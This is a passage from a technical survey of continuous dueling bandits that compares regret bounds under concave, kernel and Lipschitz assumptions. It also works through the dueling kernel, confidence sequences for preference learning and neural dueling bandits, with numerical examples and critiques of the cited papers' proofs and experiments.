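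*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) improved the rate to sqrt(T log T), which is about 3,700 for a million rounds. Kumagai assumes that the cost is twice continuously differentiable, strongly convex and smooth. The utility therefore curves downwards everywhere at least as much as one fixed parabola and at most as much as another. The link function must be symmetric and three times differentiable, with a positive slope that does not increase as the utility gap grows. The sigmoid, Thurstone's bell curve and the linear link all qualify. Kumagai also proved a lower bound showing that the rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but his upper bound contains the square root of kappa.

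Lu and colleagues show that either strong convexity or smoothness alone improves the rate from T^(3/4) to about T^(2/3), and that both together improve it to about sqrt(T). Smoothness helps because the slope changes little over a short distance, so the bias falls with h² instead of h, and the algorithm can compare actions that are further apart.

All of this assumes that a small difference in utility changes the answers proportionally. People may instead be almost indifferent until the difference is large enough to notice. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) allows link functions that are flat at zero and behave there like a polynomial whose lowest power is p. For smooth and strongly convex costs, the number of comparisons needed to get within epsilon of the optimum grows as epsilon^(-2p). With the sigmoid, p is 1, so halving the error takes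 4 times as many comparisons. With a link that is roughly cubic near zero, p is 3, so halving the error takes 64 times as many.

### Smoothness measured by a kernel

If customers like a dish either mild or very hot, its utility has two peaks and so is not concave. To cover such cases, we need to assume that the utility is smooth without restricting its overall shape. A kernel lets us use infinitely many features by penalising the weight on each.

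A kernel is a function k(x, x') that says how strongly the utilities of two actions are tied together. The squared-exponential kernel, for example, is

k(x, x') = exp(-r² / (2 l²)),

where r is the distance between the actions and l is a length-scale that the user chooses. With l = 1 gram, two dishes whose chilli content differs by 0.1 grams have a kernel value of 0.995, and at a difference of 3 grams it is 0.011.

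If we fix one action x_i, k(x, x_i) is a bump centred on x_i. The *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of the kernel contains all weighted sums of such bumps, f(x) = sum over i of a_i k(x, x_i), and the limits of such sums. The size of a function in this space is its norm, written ||f||, where

||f||² = sum over i and j of a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

The function 2k(x, 1) + 2k(x, 4) has peaks near 1 and 4 grams of chilli, and its norm is 2.84.

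The norm limits how quickly the utility can change:

|f(x) - f(x')| ≤ ||f|| × sqrt(k(x, x) + k(x', x') - 2k(x, x')).

For any function with a norm of 2.84, two dishes that differ by 0.1 grams can therefore differ by at most 0.28 in utility. Limiting the norm also rules out hidden spikes. With the rougher kernel exp(-r), a triangular spike of height 1 and half-width w has a norm of about 1/sqrt(w), so a limit of 5 excludes spikes with a half-width below 0.04. The isolated best point from the start of this section would have an infinite norm.

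The same norm can also be computed from features. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, write the kernel as an infinite sum, k(x, x') = sum over m of e_m phi_m(x) phi_m(x'), where the phi_m are features and the e_m are positive weights. If a function contains feature m with coefficient c, this adds c²/e_m to its squared norm. The features that oscillate fastest have the smallest weights, so they add the most to the squared norm for a given coefficient. A function with a bounded norm can therefore use all of the infinitely many features, but its coefficients on the fastest-oscillating ones must be small.

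Pásztor and colleagues assume that the region of actions is closed and bounded, that k(x, x) is at most 1, and that the norm of the utility is at most B. Kayal and colleagues call membership in an RKHS a very general assumption, because the spaces of common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on such a region. But a close approximation may need a very large norm, and a larger B weakens their regret bound.

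The choice of kernel also determines how smooth the function is assumed to be. Every function in the squared-exponential RKHS is infinitely differentiable, and its exact values on a short interval would determine it everywhere. This is a strong assumption about people's preferences. Matérn kernels have a parameter nu that sets the smoothness. The kernel exp(-r/l) is the case nu = 1/2, and its space includes functions with kinks. Larger values of nu require more derivatives, roughly nu + d/2 of them in d dimensions, and as nu goes to infinity the kernel becomes the squared-exponential. Users often choose nu = 3/2 or 5/2.

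### What replaces the dimension

The regret bounds for linear utilities grow with the number of features. In an RKHS that number is infinite, so theorists count how much the observations could reveal instead. The *information gain* is

gamma_T = max of 1/2 log det(I + K_T / lambda),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing T observations. K_T is the T by T table of kernel values between them, I is the identity matrix, and lambda is a positive constant that comes from the estimation method.

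With lambda = 1 and natural logarithms, 100 observations of the same action make every entry of the table 1, and the formula gives 1/2 ln 101 = 2.3. If the observations are of 100 unrelated actions, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives 50 ln 2 = 34.7. If T observations are split equally among K unrelated options, gamma_T is (K/2) ln(1 + T/K), so for a short list it is essentially the number of options times a logarithm. Similar actions give results between these extremes, because observing one partly reveals the value of the other.

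When the observations are comparisons, the table contains kernel values between pairs of actions. Kayal and colleagues point out, using a result of Pásztor and colleagues, that this does not change how fast gamma_T grows. They list these growth rates, ignoring constants and, for the Matérn kernel, logarithmic factors:

| Kernel | Growth of gamma_T |
|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d log T |
| Squared-exponential | a power of log T |
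| Matérn with parameter nu | T^(d/(2 nu + d)) |

For the Matérn kernel with nu = 5/2 and a million observations, the formula gives about 52 in two dimensions and 10,000 in ten. With nu = 3/2, it gives about 250 in two dimensions. Rougher utilities are harder to learn because each observation gives less information about neighbouring actions. More dimensions also make learning harder because there are more places to look. Kernel algorithms have regret of order gamma_T sqrt(T), or sqrt(gamma_T T) for the best of them. The first rate is no better than linear in T once d reaches 2 nu, or five when nu = 5/2.

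### Only a limit on steepness

A still weaker assumption is that the utility is *Lipschitz*, meaning that the utilities of two options differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between them. The utility may have kinks and any number of peaks. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, set the constant to 1 and let each of the d coordinates range from 0 to 1. They measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so no two utilities differ by more than 1.

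For ordinary bandits, a standard method divides the region into cubes, samples each one, discards the bad cubes and splits the rest. This fails with comparisons, because the share of comparisons a cube wins depends on its opponents. Suppose the actions in one cube have utility 0.5 and are compared with actions of utility 0, while those in another cube have utility 0.8 and are compared with actions of utility 0.9. The first cube wins 62% of its comparisons and the second only 48%, although the second is better. If both were compared with actions of utility 0.4, they would win 52% and 60%, which ranks them correctly.

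Sharma and colleagues' algorithm, ARC-Duelli, therefore compares everything with a single reference action, which it improves after each pass. Pass m goes as follows.

1. It starts with the whole region as one cube with edge 1. It keeps the reference from the previous pass and a benchmark score.
2. From a cube with edge r, it draws 16 ln(T/delta)/r² actions at random and compares each with the reference, where delta sets the allowed probability of error. The cube's score is its share of wins minus one half.
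3. If the score is more than 2r(1 + G) below the benchmark, the algorithm eliminates the cube for the rest of the pass. G is the largest slope of the link function, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid. Otherwise it splits the cube into 2^d cubes with half the edge and applies step 2 to each.
4. It stops splitting when the edge reaches 2^(-(m - 1)), and records which of these smallest cubes has the highest score.
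5. It picks the new reference at random from the sampled actions in that cube. It then compares the new reference with a fresh sample from the same cube, and the resulting score is the next benchmark.

The threshold in step 3 allows for sampling error and for variation within a cube. With the given sample size, sampling error changes a score by at most r. Utilities within a cube differ by at most r, so winning probabilities against the reference differ by at most Gr. The score and the benchmark can therefore each be off by r(1 + G), or 2r(1 + G) in total. No action is more likely to beat the reference than the best action is, so the cube containing the best action survives every pass with probability at least 1 - 2 delta.

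The number of cubes that survive depends on how many actions are nearly as good as the best one. Sharma and colleagues measure this by the *zooming dimension* d_z. For every epsilon, about epsilon^(-d_z) balls of radius epsilon are enough to cover all the actions that lose to the best one with probability at most one half plus epsilon. In two dimensions, a pointed peak like the tip of a cone has d_z = 0, because the near-best actions form a disc whose radius shrinks in proportion to epsilon. For a rounded peak, the radius shrinks only as sqrt(epsilon), so covering the disc takes about 1/epsilon balls and d_z = 1. A flat plateau at the top has d_z = 2.

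The regret follows from this count. About r^(-d_z) cubes with edge r survive, each needs about 1/r² comparisons, and each comparison adds regret of about r, which makes r^(-(d_z + 1)) altogether. If the algorithm then stops exploring and compares the reference with itself, the remaining rounds add about rT. The two amounts are equal at r = T^(-1/(d_z + 2)), and the regret is of order

T^((d_z + 1)/(d_z + 2)),

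up to logarithmic factors. That is T^(1/2) for the pointed peak, T^(2/3) for the rounded one and T^(3/4) for the plateau.

Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate, but only for the linear link. Like Ailon and colleagues, they carry over a known lower bound by using a dueling algorithm to solve an ordinary bandit problem. For each pair, they try both actions, each of which pays 0 or 1, and declare the one with the higher payoff the winner, breaking ties with a coin toss. This reproduces the linear link exactly but not the sigmoid, for which their paper leaves the question open.

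They tested ARC-Duelli with the sigmoid on the unit square, using the utility

f(x) = 1 - (2/3) |x - (0.3, 0.1)| - (1/3) |x - (0.9, 0.9)|,

which has a pointed peak at (0.3, 0.1). The first reference was (0.9, 0.9), far from the best action. In all 50 runs of 100 million comparisons, the reference moved close to the peak. The regret was well below that of Interleaved Filter on a uniform grid.

This is weak evidence that eliminating cubes helps. The largest utility gap on this square is about 0.63, so no score can fall much more than 0.15 below the benchmark. The elimination threshold for cubes with edge 1/16 is 0.156, so the algorithm cannot eliminate any cubes until the edge is 1/32. Sampling all 1,024 cubes of that size would take over 300 million comparisons. If the experiment used the published constants, the algorithm was in effect also searching a uniform grid, and its advantage must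 have come from something else, such as the common reference. The test function is also concave, so it lacks the multiple peaks that a Lipschitz method is meant to handle.

### One recipe under different assumptions

Suppose a cook adjusts the salt and chilli in a dish, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how regret grows for three possible utilities, ignoring constants and logarithms. A dash means the assumption does not hold.

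| Assumption | One rounded peak | One pointed peak | Two rounded peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave and smooth | T^(1/2) | – | – |
| Concave | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | – |
| Matérn kernel, nu = 5/2 | T^(0.64) | – | T^(0.64) |
| Lipschitz | T^(2/3) | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |

The Matérn row uses the sqrt(gamma_T T) bound. For a million rounds, the four rates are about 1,000 for T^(1/2), 7,200 for T^(0.64), 10,000 for T^(2/3) and 32,000 for T^(3/4).

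A stronger assumption usually gives a lower rate, but the pointed peak is an exception. There the Lipschitz algorithm has a better guarantee than the algorithm for concave utilities, because it exploits the small number of near-best actions. However, it achieves this rate only when given the value d_z = 0 in advance.

The differences are moderate in two dimensions but grow with the number of ingredients. With ten ingredients and a rounded peak, d_z is 5 and the Lipschitz rate is T^(6/7), or about 0.14 per round after a million rounds. The Matérn rate is T^(5/6), or 0.1 per round. Concavity, if it holds, helps a great deal in high dimensions, because for strongly concave and smooth utilities the exponent stays at 1/2 and only the constant factor grows.

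### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

Assuming too little smoothness is usually safer than assuming too much. If the cook uses a Matérn kernel with nu = 3/2 when 5/2 would have been justified, the regret rate in two dimensions rises from T^(0.64) to T^(0.7), which is about twice as large at a million rounds. If the true utility is rougher than the kernel allows, or its norm exceeds B, the error bars may be too narrow and the guarantee no longer applies. An algorithm that uses these error bars to discard actions permanently may then discard the best one.

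A method that relies on concavity fails differently, by getting stuck at a local maximum. If a dish's appeal has a low peak at mild and a higher one at very hot, a learner that starts near mild climbs the low peak and stays there. It then compares only dishes close to that peak, so it gets no evidence that a much hotter dish would be better.

ARC-Duelli must be given an upper limit on the slope of the link function. Sharma and colleagues warn that if this limit is too low, the algorithm may eliminate the cube that contains the best action, while a limit that is much too high keeps bad cubes and increases the regret. A utility steeper than assumed has the same effect as a limit that is too low, because winning probabilities vary more within a cube than the threshold allows. The algorithm also uses d_z to decide how many passes to make, which Sharma and colleagues list as a limitation. With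 a million rounds, it makes 11 passes if d_z is set to 0 but 6 if it is set to 2. A user who expects a plateau (d_z = 2) when the peak is pointed (d_z = 0) would therefore stop at cubes with edge 1/32 instead of 1/1,024, and spend the remaining rounds on a less accurate choice.

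## How is a utility function estimated from comparisons, and how sure can one be of it?

A learner with a kernel and a limit B on the norm must still estimate f from a list of wins and losses. For a linear utility, it picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With infinitely many features, this method fails after a single comparison. If a dish with 1 gram of salt beats one with no salt, that answer is more probable the larger f(1) - f(0) is, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

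The usual remedy is a penalty on the norm. Pásztor and colleagues choose the function that minimises

L(f) = - sum over i of [y_i log s(f(x_i) - f(x'_i)) + (1 - y_i) log(1 - s(f(x_i) - f(x'_i)))] + (lambda/2) ||f||²,

where y_i is 1 if x_i beat x'_i and 0 otherwise. An answer to which f gave probability p adds -log p to the sum. That is 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 2.3 for p = 0.1, so a function pays heavily for confident mistakes. The constant lambda sets how much better the fit must be to justify a rougher function. Developers of language models train reward models on the same sum, as a later section explains.

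### A kernel for pairs

The answers depend only on differences in f, so we can treat the difference h(x, x') = f(x) - f(x') as the unknown function. It takes a pair of actions and needs its own kernel.

In an RKHS, the value f(x) is the inner product of f with the bump k(., x), and k(x, x') is the inner product of two bumps. The difference f(x) - f(x') is therefore the inner product of f with k(., x) - k(., x'). Taking the inner product of two such differences and multiplying out gives

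kD((x1, x1'), (x2, x2')) = k(x1, x2) + k(x1', x2') - k(x1, x2') - k(x1', x2).

Pásztor and colleagues call this the *dueling kernel*. Suppose a cook compares dishes with 0, 1 and 2 grams of salt and uses the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1. Then k(0, 1) = k(1, 2) = 0.6065 and k(0, 2) = 0.1353, which gives the following values.

| Pairs | Calculation | Dueling kernel |
|---|---|---|
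| (0, 1) with itself | 1 + 1 - 2 × 0.6065 | 0.787 |
| (0, 2) with itself | 1 + 1 - 2 × 0.1353 | 1.729 |
| (0, 1) with (1, 2) | 0.6065 + 0.6065 - 0.1353 - 1 | 0.078 |
| (0, 1) with (1, 0) | 0.6065 + 0.6065 - 1 - 1 | -0.787 |

Suppose f is drawn at random from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint bell curve, here with covariances given by k. These values of the dueling kernel are then the variances and covariances of the utility differences before any data arrive. The difference between 0 and 2 grams has the larger variance because those dishes are less alike. Swapping the two dishes in a pair reverses the sign of their utility difference, and so of its covariance with the other differences. The difference between a dish and itself has variance zero.

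The covariance of 0.078 between neighbouring pairs corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1. Under this kernel, 1 gram beating 0 grams is very weak evidence that 2 grams would beat 1 gram. For a linear utility with the single feature x, the correlation is 1, which is why the linear learner in the earlier salt example so quickly predicted that more salt is always better.

The limit on the norm of f must also hold for h. Adding a constant to f leaves h unchanged, so h determines f only if no two functions in the space differ by a constant. Pásztor and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the kernel's eigenfunctions, the features phi_m of its infinite sum, each average to zero over the region. Every f in the space then also averages to zero, each h comes from exactly one f, and ||h|| = ||f||.

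They add that common kernels such as the Matérn meet this condition on symmetric regions. That cannot be right for a kernel that is positive everywhere, because the bump k(., x) is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions and would average to zero if they all did. For example, with the kernel exp(-r) on the interval from 0 to 2, the space contains the constant function 1, which has a norm of 1.41, although its h is zero. However, the error bars below need only an upper limit on the norm of h. This norm is the smallest among all functions that differ from f by a constant, so it never exceeds ||f||, and B remains a valid limit.

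### One weight per comparison

Minimising the loss over an infinite-dimensional space looks hopeless, but the *representer theorem* reduces it to a finite problem. Write z_i for the i-th pair compared. After t comparisons, the best function has the form

h_t(z) = sum over i of alpha_i kD(z, z_i),

with one weight alpha_i for each comparison. To see why, split any candidate function into a sum of this kind and a remainder that is orthogonal to every kD(., z_i). The remainder is zero at all the observed pairs, so it does not improve the fit, but it does add to the norm. Dropping it always lowers the loss.

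Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives the weights a simple meaning:

alpha_i = [y_i - s(h_t(z_i))] / lambda.

Each weight is the answer minus its predicted probability, divided by lambda. The better the fitted function h_t predicts an answer, the smaller that answer's weight. No formula gives the weights directly, because the predicted probabilities depend on h_t, which itself depends on the weights. But the loss is convex, so gradient descent finds its minimum.

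By the definition of the norm, the ||h||² in the penalty is the sum over i and j of alpha_i alpha_j kD(z_i, z_j), or alpha^T K alpha, where K is the table of kernel values between the observed pairs. Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues both print the plain sum of the squared weights instead when they write out the finite problem. The two agree only if K is the identity matrix, which means that the pairs are unrelated and each has variance 1. If the cook compares 0 and 1 grams n times, the printed penalty is too small by a factor of 0.787n, or 79 after 100 comparisons.

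This slip does not affect the confidence proof by Pásztor and colleagues, because the proof uses weights on features, where the squared norm is the sum of the squared weights. But a program that minimises the printed formula computes a different estimate, which the theorem does not cover.

Suppose that 1 gram has beaten 0 grams in 8 of 10 comparisons, and let lambda be 1. The raw share of wins corresponds to a utility gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which the penalty reduces to 0.82. The same fit implies that 2 grams would beat 1 gram 52% of the time and 0 grams 71% of the time, though the cook has never served a dish with 2 grams. An amount of 5 grams is too far from the data for the kernel to link them, so its estimated utility is halfway between those of 0 and 1 grams.

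### Error bars for every pair in every round

The uncertainty about a pair z has almost the same form as in ordinary regression:

sigma_t²(z) = kD(z, z) - k_t(z)^T (K + lambda kappa I)^-1 k_t(z),

where k_t(z) lists the kernel values between z and the observed pairs. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the part that the comparisons have removed. Multiplying lambda by kappa allows for the flat parts of the sigmoid. For utility gaps of up to 2, kappa is 9.5, and the ten comparisons of 0 with 1 grams have the following effect.

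| Pair | sigma before | sigma after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 grams | 0.887 | 0.656 |
| 1 and 2 grams | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| 0 and 2 grams | 1.315 | 1.140 |

Pásztor and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 - delta, for all rounds t and all pairs (x, x'),

|s(h_t(x, x')) - s(f(x) - f(x'))| ≤ beta_t sigma_t(x, x'), where

beta_t = 4LB + 2L sqrt((2 kappa / lambda) (gamma_t + log(1/delta))).

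Error bars of this kind form a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only at one moment fixed in advance. A bandit learner uses its intervals after every answer to choose the next pair, so over thousands of rounds an ordinary interval would very probably miss the true value at some point.

L is the largest slope of the sigmoid, 1/4, and converts errors in utility into errors in probability. The term 4LB accounts for the error added by the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero and so distorts it more when the true function is larger. Under the square root, log(1/delta) sets the confidence level, and the information gain gamma_t, computed with the dueling kernel, accounts for the many pairs and for the learner choosing them as it goes along. The factor kappa/lambda grows when some answers are nearly certain in advance and falls when the penalty is stronger.

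The estimate has no closed form, so the proof uses the gradient of the loss. Let psi_i be the infinite list of features of the i-th pair, theta* the true weights on these features, and theta^ the estimated weights.

1. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the sum of y_i psi_i equals g(theta^), where g(theta) = sum over i of s(theta · psi_i) psi_i + lambda theta.
2. Each answer is its true probability plus noise: y_i = s(theta* · psi_i) + e_i. Substituting this gives g(theta^) - g(theta*) = sum over i of e_i psi_i - lambda theta*.
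3. The noise averages to zero whatever happened before, so its sum behaves like a random walk. An inequality stated by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori in 2013 bounds the length of this walk at all times simultaneously. Measured relative to the matrix V = sum of psi_i psi_i^T + lambda kappa I, the length is at most sqrt((gamma_t + log(1/delta))/2). The penalty adds at most B sqrt(lambda/kappa).
4. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/kappa over the relevant range. Two sets of weights can therefore be at most kappa times as far apart as their values of g.
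5. Multiplying this distance by the width of a pair relative to V, which is sigma_t / sqrt(lambda kappa), bounds the error in its utility difference. Multiplying by L turns that into an error in probability.

These steps give only a quarter of beta_t. The rest is needed because the proof replaces any estimate whose norm exceeds B with the nearest permitted function, and because the bound must hold for every function in the confidence set as well as for the estimate.

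The resulting error bars are very wide. With B = lambda = 1, delta = 0.05 and kappa = 9.5, the error bar on the winning probability is still at least ±0.20 after 10,000 comparisons of 0 with 1 grams, while an ordinary 95% interval from the same answers is ±0.01. Using a quarter of beta_t still gives ±0.05. The error bars are wider partly because they allow the answers to influence which pairs are chosen. Kayal and colleagues prove a bound without gamma_t for pairs chosen independently of the answers, which is discussed in a later section.

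### Functions that fit almost as well

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, keep every function whose norm is at most B and whose log-likelihood is within some threshold of the maximum, rather than building an interval around a single estimate. The error bar for a pair of points runs from the smallest to the largest difference in utility between them under any of these functions. The representer theorem again reduces the search for these extremes to a finite-dimensional problem, which is convex.

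For the 8 wins in 10 comparisons, a threshold of 1 keeps winning probabilities between about 0.59 and 0.93, if B is large enough not to interfere. The utility gap is then between 0.36 and 2.7, with the best fit at 1.39. The range extends further above the best fit than below it because large gaps are hard to tell apart. Intervals based on the likelihood adapt to this automatically, but those based on kappa do not.

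To guarantee that the true f survives in every round, Xu and colleagues need a threshold of about

sqrt(32 t B² log(pi² t² N / (6 delta))).

N is the covering number, the number of functions needed so that every permitted function lies close to one of them. Its logarithm grows about as fast as the information gain. For ten comparisons with B = 1 and delta = 0.05, the threshold is at least 51, which excludes nothing at all. (With a single unknown number, the textbook threshold for a 95% interval is 1.92.)

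The growth with sqrt(t) also slows learning. Xu and colleagues show that the sum of squared errors in the utility differences over the observed pairs is at most of order sqrt(t), ignoring the covering number. The average squared error therefore falls as 1/sqrt(t) and the typical error as t^(-1/4). Halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the 4 times that is usual in statistics.

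Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the same kind of set but prove that a smaller threshold is enough:

5/2 + 60(2S + 1) log(N (e + log(1 + t)) / delta),

where utilities lie between -S and S. Apart from the covering number, this barely grows with t, so the typical error can again fall at the usual rate. The constants are large, however. With S = B = 1 and log N = 50 in both formulas, the newer threshold is the smaller of the two only after about 40,000 comparisons.

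To bound the error for a new pair, Xu and colleagues use the kernel k(x1, x2) + k(x1', x2') instead of the dueling kernel. This kernel treats the two sides of a comparison as if they had separate utility functions. A dish compared with itself therefore starts with a variance of 2, although the difference in utility is certain to be zero. The bound is valid but wider than necessary.

Both approaches need a value for B, which nobody knows in practice. Xu and colleagues suggest doubling B whenever even the best permitted function fits the answers implausibly badly. In an illustration of their method, they set the threshold to a constant 1.0, and the range narrows around the true function as the number of random comparisons grows from 5 to 15. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies these sets to room temperature and leaves the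 threshold for the user to set. That is sensible, given how large the theoretical values are, but the guarantee no longer applies.

A Bayesian statistician would put a Gaussian process prior on f and update it with the answers. Because of the sigmoid, the updated distribution is not a Gaussian process, and *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with Thurstone's bell-curve link. With the sigmoid and prior covariance k/lambda, the peak of the updated distribution is exactly the penalised estimate above. Bayesian intervals are usually much narrower, but they are right on average over functions drawn from the prior, while a confidence sequence covers every function with a norm of at most B. The two traditions also share tools such as the dueling kernel, on which *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* bases its method.

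### Treating wins as ordinary measurements

Several earlier kernel methods, including one by Kirschner and Krause from 2021, use least squares instead of the logistic loss. They record a win as 1 and a loss as 0 and fit the probability of winning, treating each answer as a noisy measurement of it. The estimate then has an explicit formula, and error bars for ordinary kernel regression apply.

Pásztor and colleagues object that this solves a classification problem with a regression model. It requires the winning probability, as well as the utility, to have a bounded norm in the RKHS, and nothing keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose dishes with 0 and 1 grams of salt have each won all of a great many comparisons with a bland reference dish. With the kernel from the example, least squares predicts that a dish with half a gram would win 110% of the time. *Preferential Bayesian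 Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) also models the winning probability of each duel directly, but it avoids this error by using a likelihood for yes-or-no answers.

Other methods estimate the *Borda score* of an action, its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the whole region. The scores of restaurants A, B and C are 0.704, 0.5 and 0.296 if a restaurant can be drawn as its own opponent. Drawing the opponent at random gives an ordinary bandit problem, as in the reduction by Ailon and colleagues, and the best action is the same under the Bradley-Terry model. Kayal and colleagues point out that these methods make strong assumptions about the score itself, which do not follow from smoothness of f alone.

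Unlike the opponents in Doubler, these random opponents never improve, so cumulative regret grows in proportion to T. Comparisons with them also give little information about the best actions. If most opponents have utilities near 0, actions with utilities of 5 and 6 win about 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and these rates are hard to tell apart. If the two actions were compared directly, the better one would win 73% of the time.

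### Testing the estimates on the Ackley function

To find out how much the logistic loss helps, Pásztor and colleagues tested it on a simpler problem with a fixed opponent of utility zero. The learner chooses one action x and wins with probability s(f(x)). All four algorithms choose the action with the highest upper end of its error bar and differ only in how they estimate f:

- LGP-UCB uses the penalised logistic loss with a kernel.
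- GP-UCB uses least squares with a kernel.
- Ind-UCB treats each action separately.
- Log-UCB1 uses the logistic loss with a linear utility.

The Ackley function has one high peak in the middle of a square, surrounded by many small ones. Pásztor and colleagues scaled it to run from -3 to 3, placed a grid of 100 points on the square and ran each algorithm for 2,000 rounds with 20 random seeds. They repeated the test with six other standard functions. The table gives the average regret, measured in winning probability.

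| Function | LGP-UCB | GP-UCB | Ind-UCB | Log-UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 24 | 96 | 480 | 1,810 |
| Branin | 75 | 45 | 142 | 1,810 |
| Eggholder | 167 | 152 | 560 | 1,041 |
| Hölder | 57 | 150 | 426 | 106 |
| Matyas | 37 | 50 | 138 | 920 |
| Michalewicz | 284 | 175 | 566 | 1,810 |
| Rosenbrock | 9 | 26 | 76 | 897 |

On Ackley, the logistic loss gives a quarter of the regret of least squares. Sharing information between neighbouring actions matters even more, since both kernel methods do far better than Ind-UCB on every function. The worst action on Ackley adds s(3) - s(-3) = 0.905 to the regret each round, so the maximum over 2,000 rounds is 1,810. The linear model, Log-UCB1, reaches this maximum, so it must have chosen the worst action in every round. A linear utility always has its highest value at a corner, and on Ackley the corners are the worst points of the grid. On Hölder,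 whose highest points lie near the corners, the linear model beats GP-UCB.

The paper's main text shows only the Ackley result. Across all seven functions, the logistic loss has lower regret on four and least squares on three. The difference on Eggholder is well within the random variation between runs, but least squares is clearly better on Michalewicz. The evidence therefore supports using a kernel much more strongly than it supports using the logistic loss.

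The experiments also do not test the confidence sequence itself. Pásztor and colleagues set beta to 1 for both kernel methods instead of using the theorem's value, so the tested error bars have no guarantee. They set the noise variance to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss. If this 0.25 replaces lambda × kappa in sigma_t, ten comparisons of 0 grams with 1 gram give an error bar of ±0.16, which is about one standard error of the share of wins.

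### Error bars from a neural network

A kernel fixes in advance which actions count as similar. *Neural Dueling Bandits* instead estimates the utility with a neural network whose output h(x; theta) is the score of action x. Training minimises the same logistic loss on score differences, divided by the layer width m, plus a penalty (lambda/2) ||theta - theta_0||², where theta_0 is the random initial weights.

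The error bars come from the gradient g(x; theta_0), which lists how much the score of x would change with a small change in each weight of the untrained network. The method sets up the untrained network so that it gives every action a score of 0. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values,

h(x; theta) ≈ g(x; theta_0) · (theta - theta_0).

This is a linear utility with one feature per network weight, so the theory for linear utilities applies again. The feature difference for a pair (x, x') is [g(x; theta_0) - g(x'; theta_0)] / sqrt(m), and the pair's uncertainty sigma depends on how much data the learner has in that direction. Equivalently, the gradients define a kernel, g(x; theta_0) · g(x'; theta_0) / m, whose limit for very wide networks is the *neural tangent kernel*. The error bars are the same as those for the corresponding dueling kernel.

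The theorem in *Neural Dueling Bandits* bounds the error in every utility difference by nu × sigma + 2 epsilon. The factor nu plays the part of beta_t, and epsilon is the error of the linear approximation:

epsilon = C m^(-1/6) sqrt(log m) D³ (t/lambda)^(4/3),

with D the number of layers and C a constant. The proof needs epsilon to be of order 1/T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires a width of about T^14, which for 1,000 rounds is 10^42 units in each layer. The networks in the experiments have 50.

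Assuming such a wide network also removes the main reason for using a neural network, which is that it develops new features during training. In the wide limit, each weight moves so little that the gradients keep their random initial values, and the network behaves like a kernel method. *Neural Dueling Bandits* justifies using networks by the limited expressive power of Gaussian processes, but its guarantee covers only networks that behave like Gaussian processes. The theorem also assumes a finite number of options per round and an invertible kernel matrix over every option offered in any round. Taken literally, the second condition rules out offering the same option twice.

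The tested algorithm differs from the theory in other ways. It uses gradients at the current weights instead of the initial ones, sets nu to 1 and pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards theta_0. It retrains the network only every 20 rounds, with 50 gradient steps each time. These choices let the network learn features, which probably helps, but the proof does not cover any of them.

Each round of the experiments offers five options, each with five features. The utility is either 10(x · theta)² or cos(3 x · theta), where theta is now a fixed random list of five numbers. Over 20 repetitions, the neural algorithms have much lower regret than CoLSTIM and two other linear methods, whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This confirms that linear methods fail on nonlinear utilities, but it is no evidence that the network's estimates or error bars are better than a kernel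 method's, because the experiments did not include one.

The sets of Ben Yahmed and colleagues can avoid the linear approximation, because they can be defined for any class of functions, including networks of ordinary width. The error bar for a pair is then the largest difference between the predictions for that pair from any two networks that fit the answers almost as well as the best one. Finding this difference is a convex problem for a kernel but not for a network, so a search may miss the two networks that differ most and give an error bar that is too narrow.

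## Which two options should be compared next?

An ordinary bandit algorithm with error bars can try the action whose error bar reaches highest. That action is either good or poorly known, so trying it brings utility or information. A dueling bandit has to choose two actions at once. Comparing the apparent best action with itself should give the least regret, but it gives no information. Comparing two dishes that differ by 0.1 grams of salt gives hardly any. With the squared-exponential kernel from the earlier example, the uncertainty sigma of such a pair is at most 0.1, compared with 1.4 for two unrelated dishes. Comparing two dishes that nobody has tried gives a lot of information, but they may both be terrible. Pásztor and colleagues therefore describe a two-level trade-off, in which the learner has to balance exploration and exploitation within each pair as well as across rounds.

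Suppose that after some rounds a learner estimates the utilities of the three restaurants as 0.6 for A, 0 for B and -0.4 for C. The true values are still 1, 0 and -1. The table shows the learner's estimated winning probabilities with error bars, and the true regret of each comparison.

| Pair | Estimated chance that the first wins | Range | Probability regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 ± 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.116 |
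| A and C | 0.73 ± 0.25 | 0.48 to 0.98 | 0.190 |
| B and C | 0.60 ± 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.306 |

Every range includes one half, so the learner cannot yet rule out any restaurant.

### Simple rules and their weaknesses

MaxInP compares the pair of remaining actions with the widest error bar, which here is B and C. This comparison is the most informative but also has the highest regret. The rule does not use the fact that A already looks best, so it keeps sending customers to poor restaurants until the error bars exclude them. Excluding poor actions can take a long time on a continuous region, because almost every action is plausible at the start.

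Choosing the pair with the highest upper end, which is A against C at 0.98, fails for a different reason. An action is likely to win when its opponent is weak, so this rule tends to select pairs with a weak opponent.

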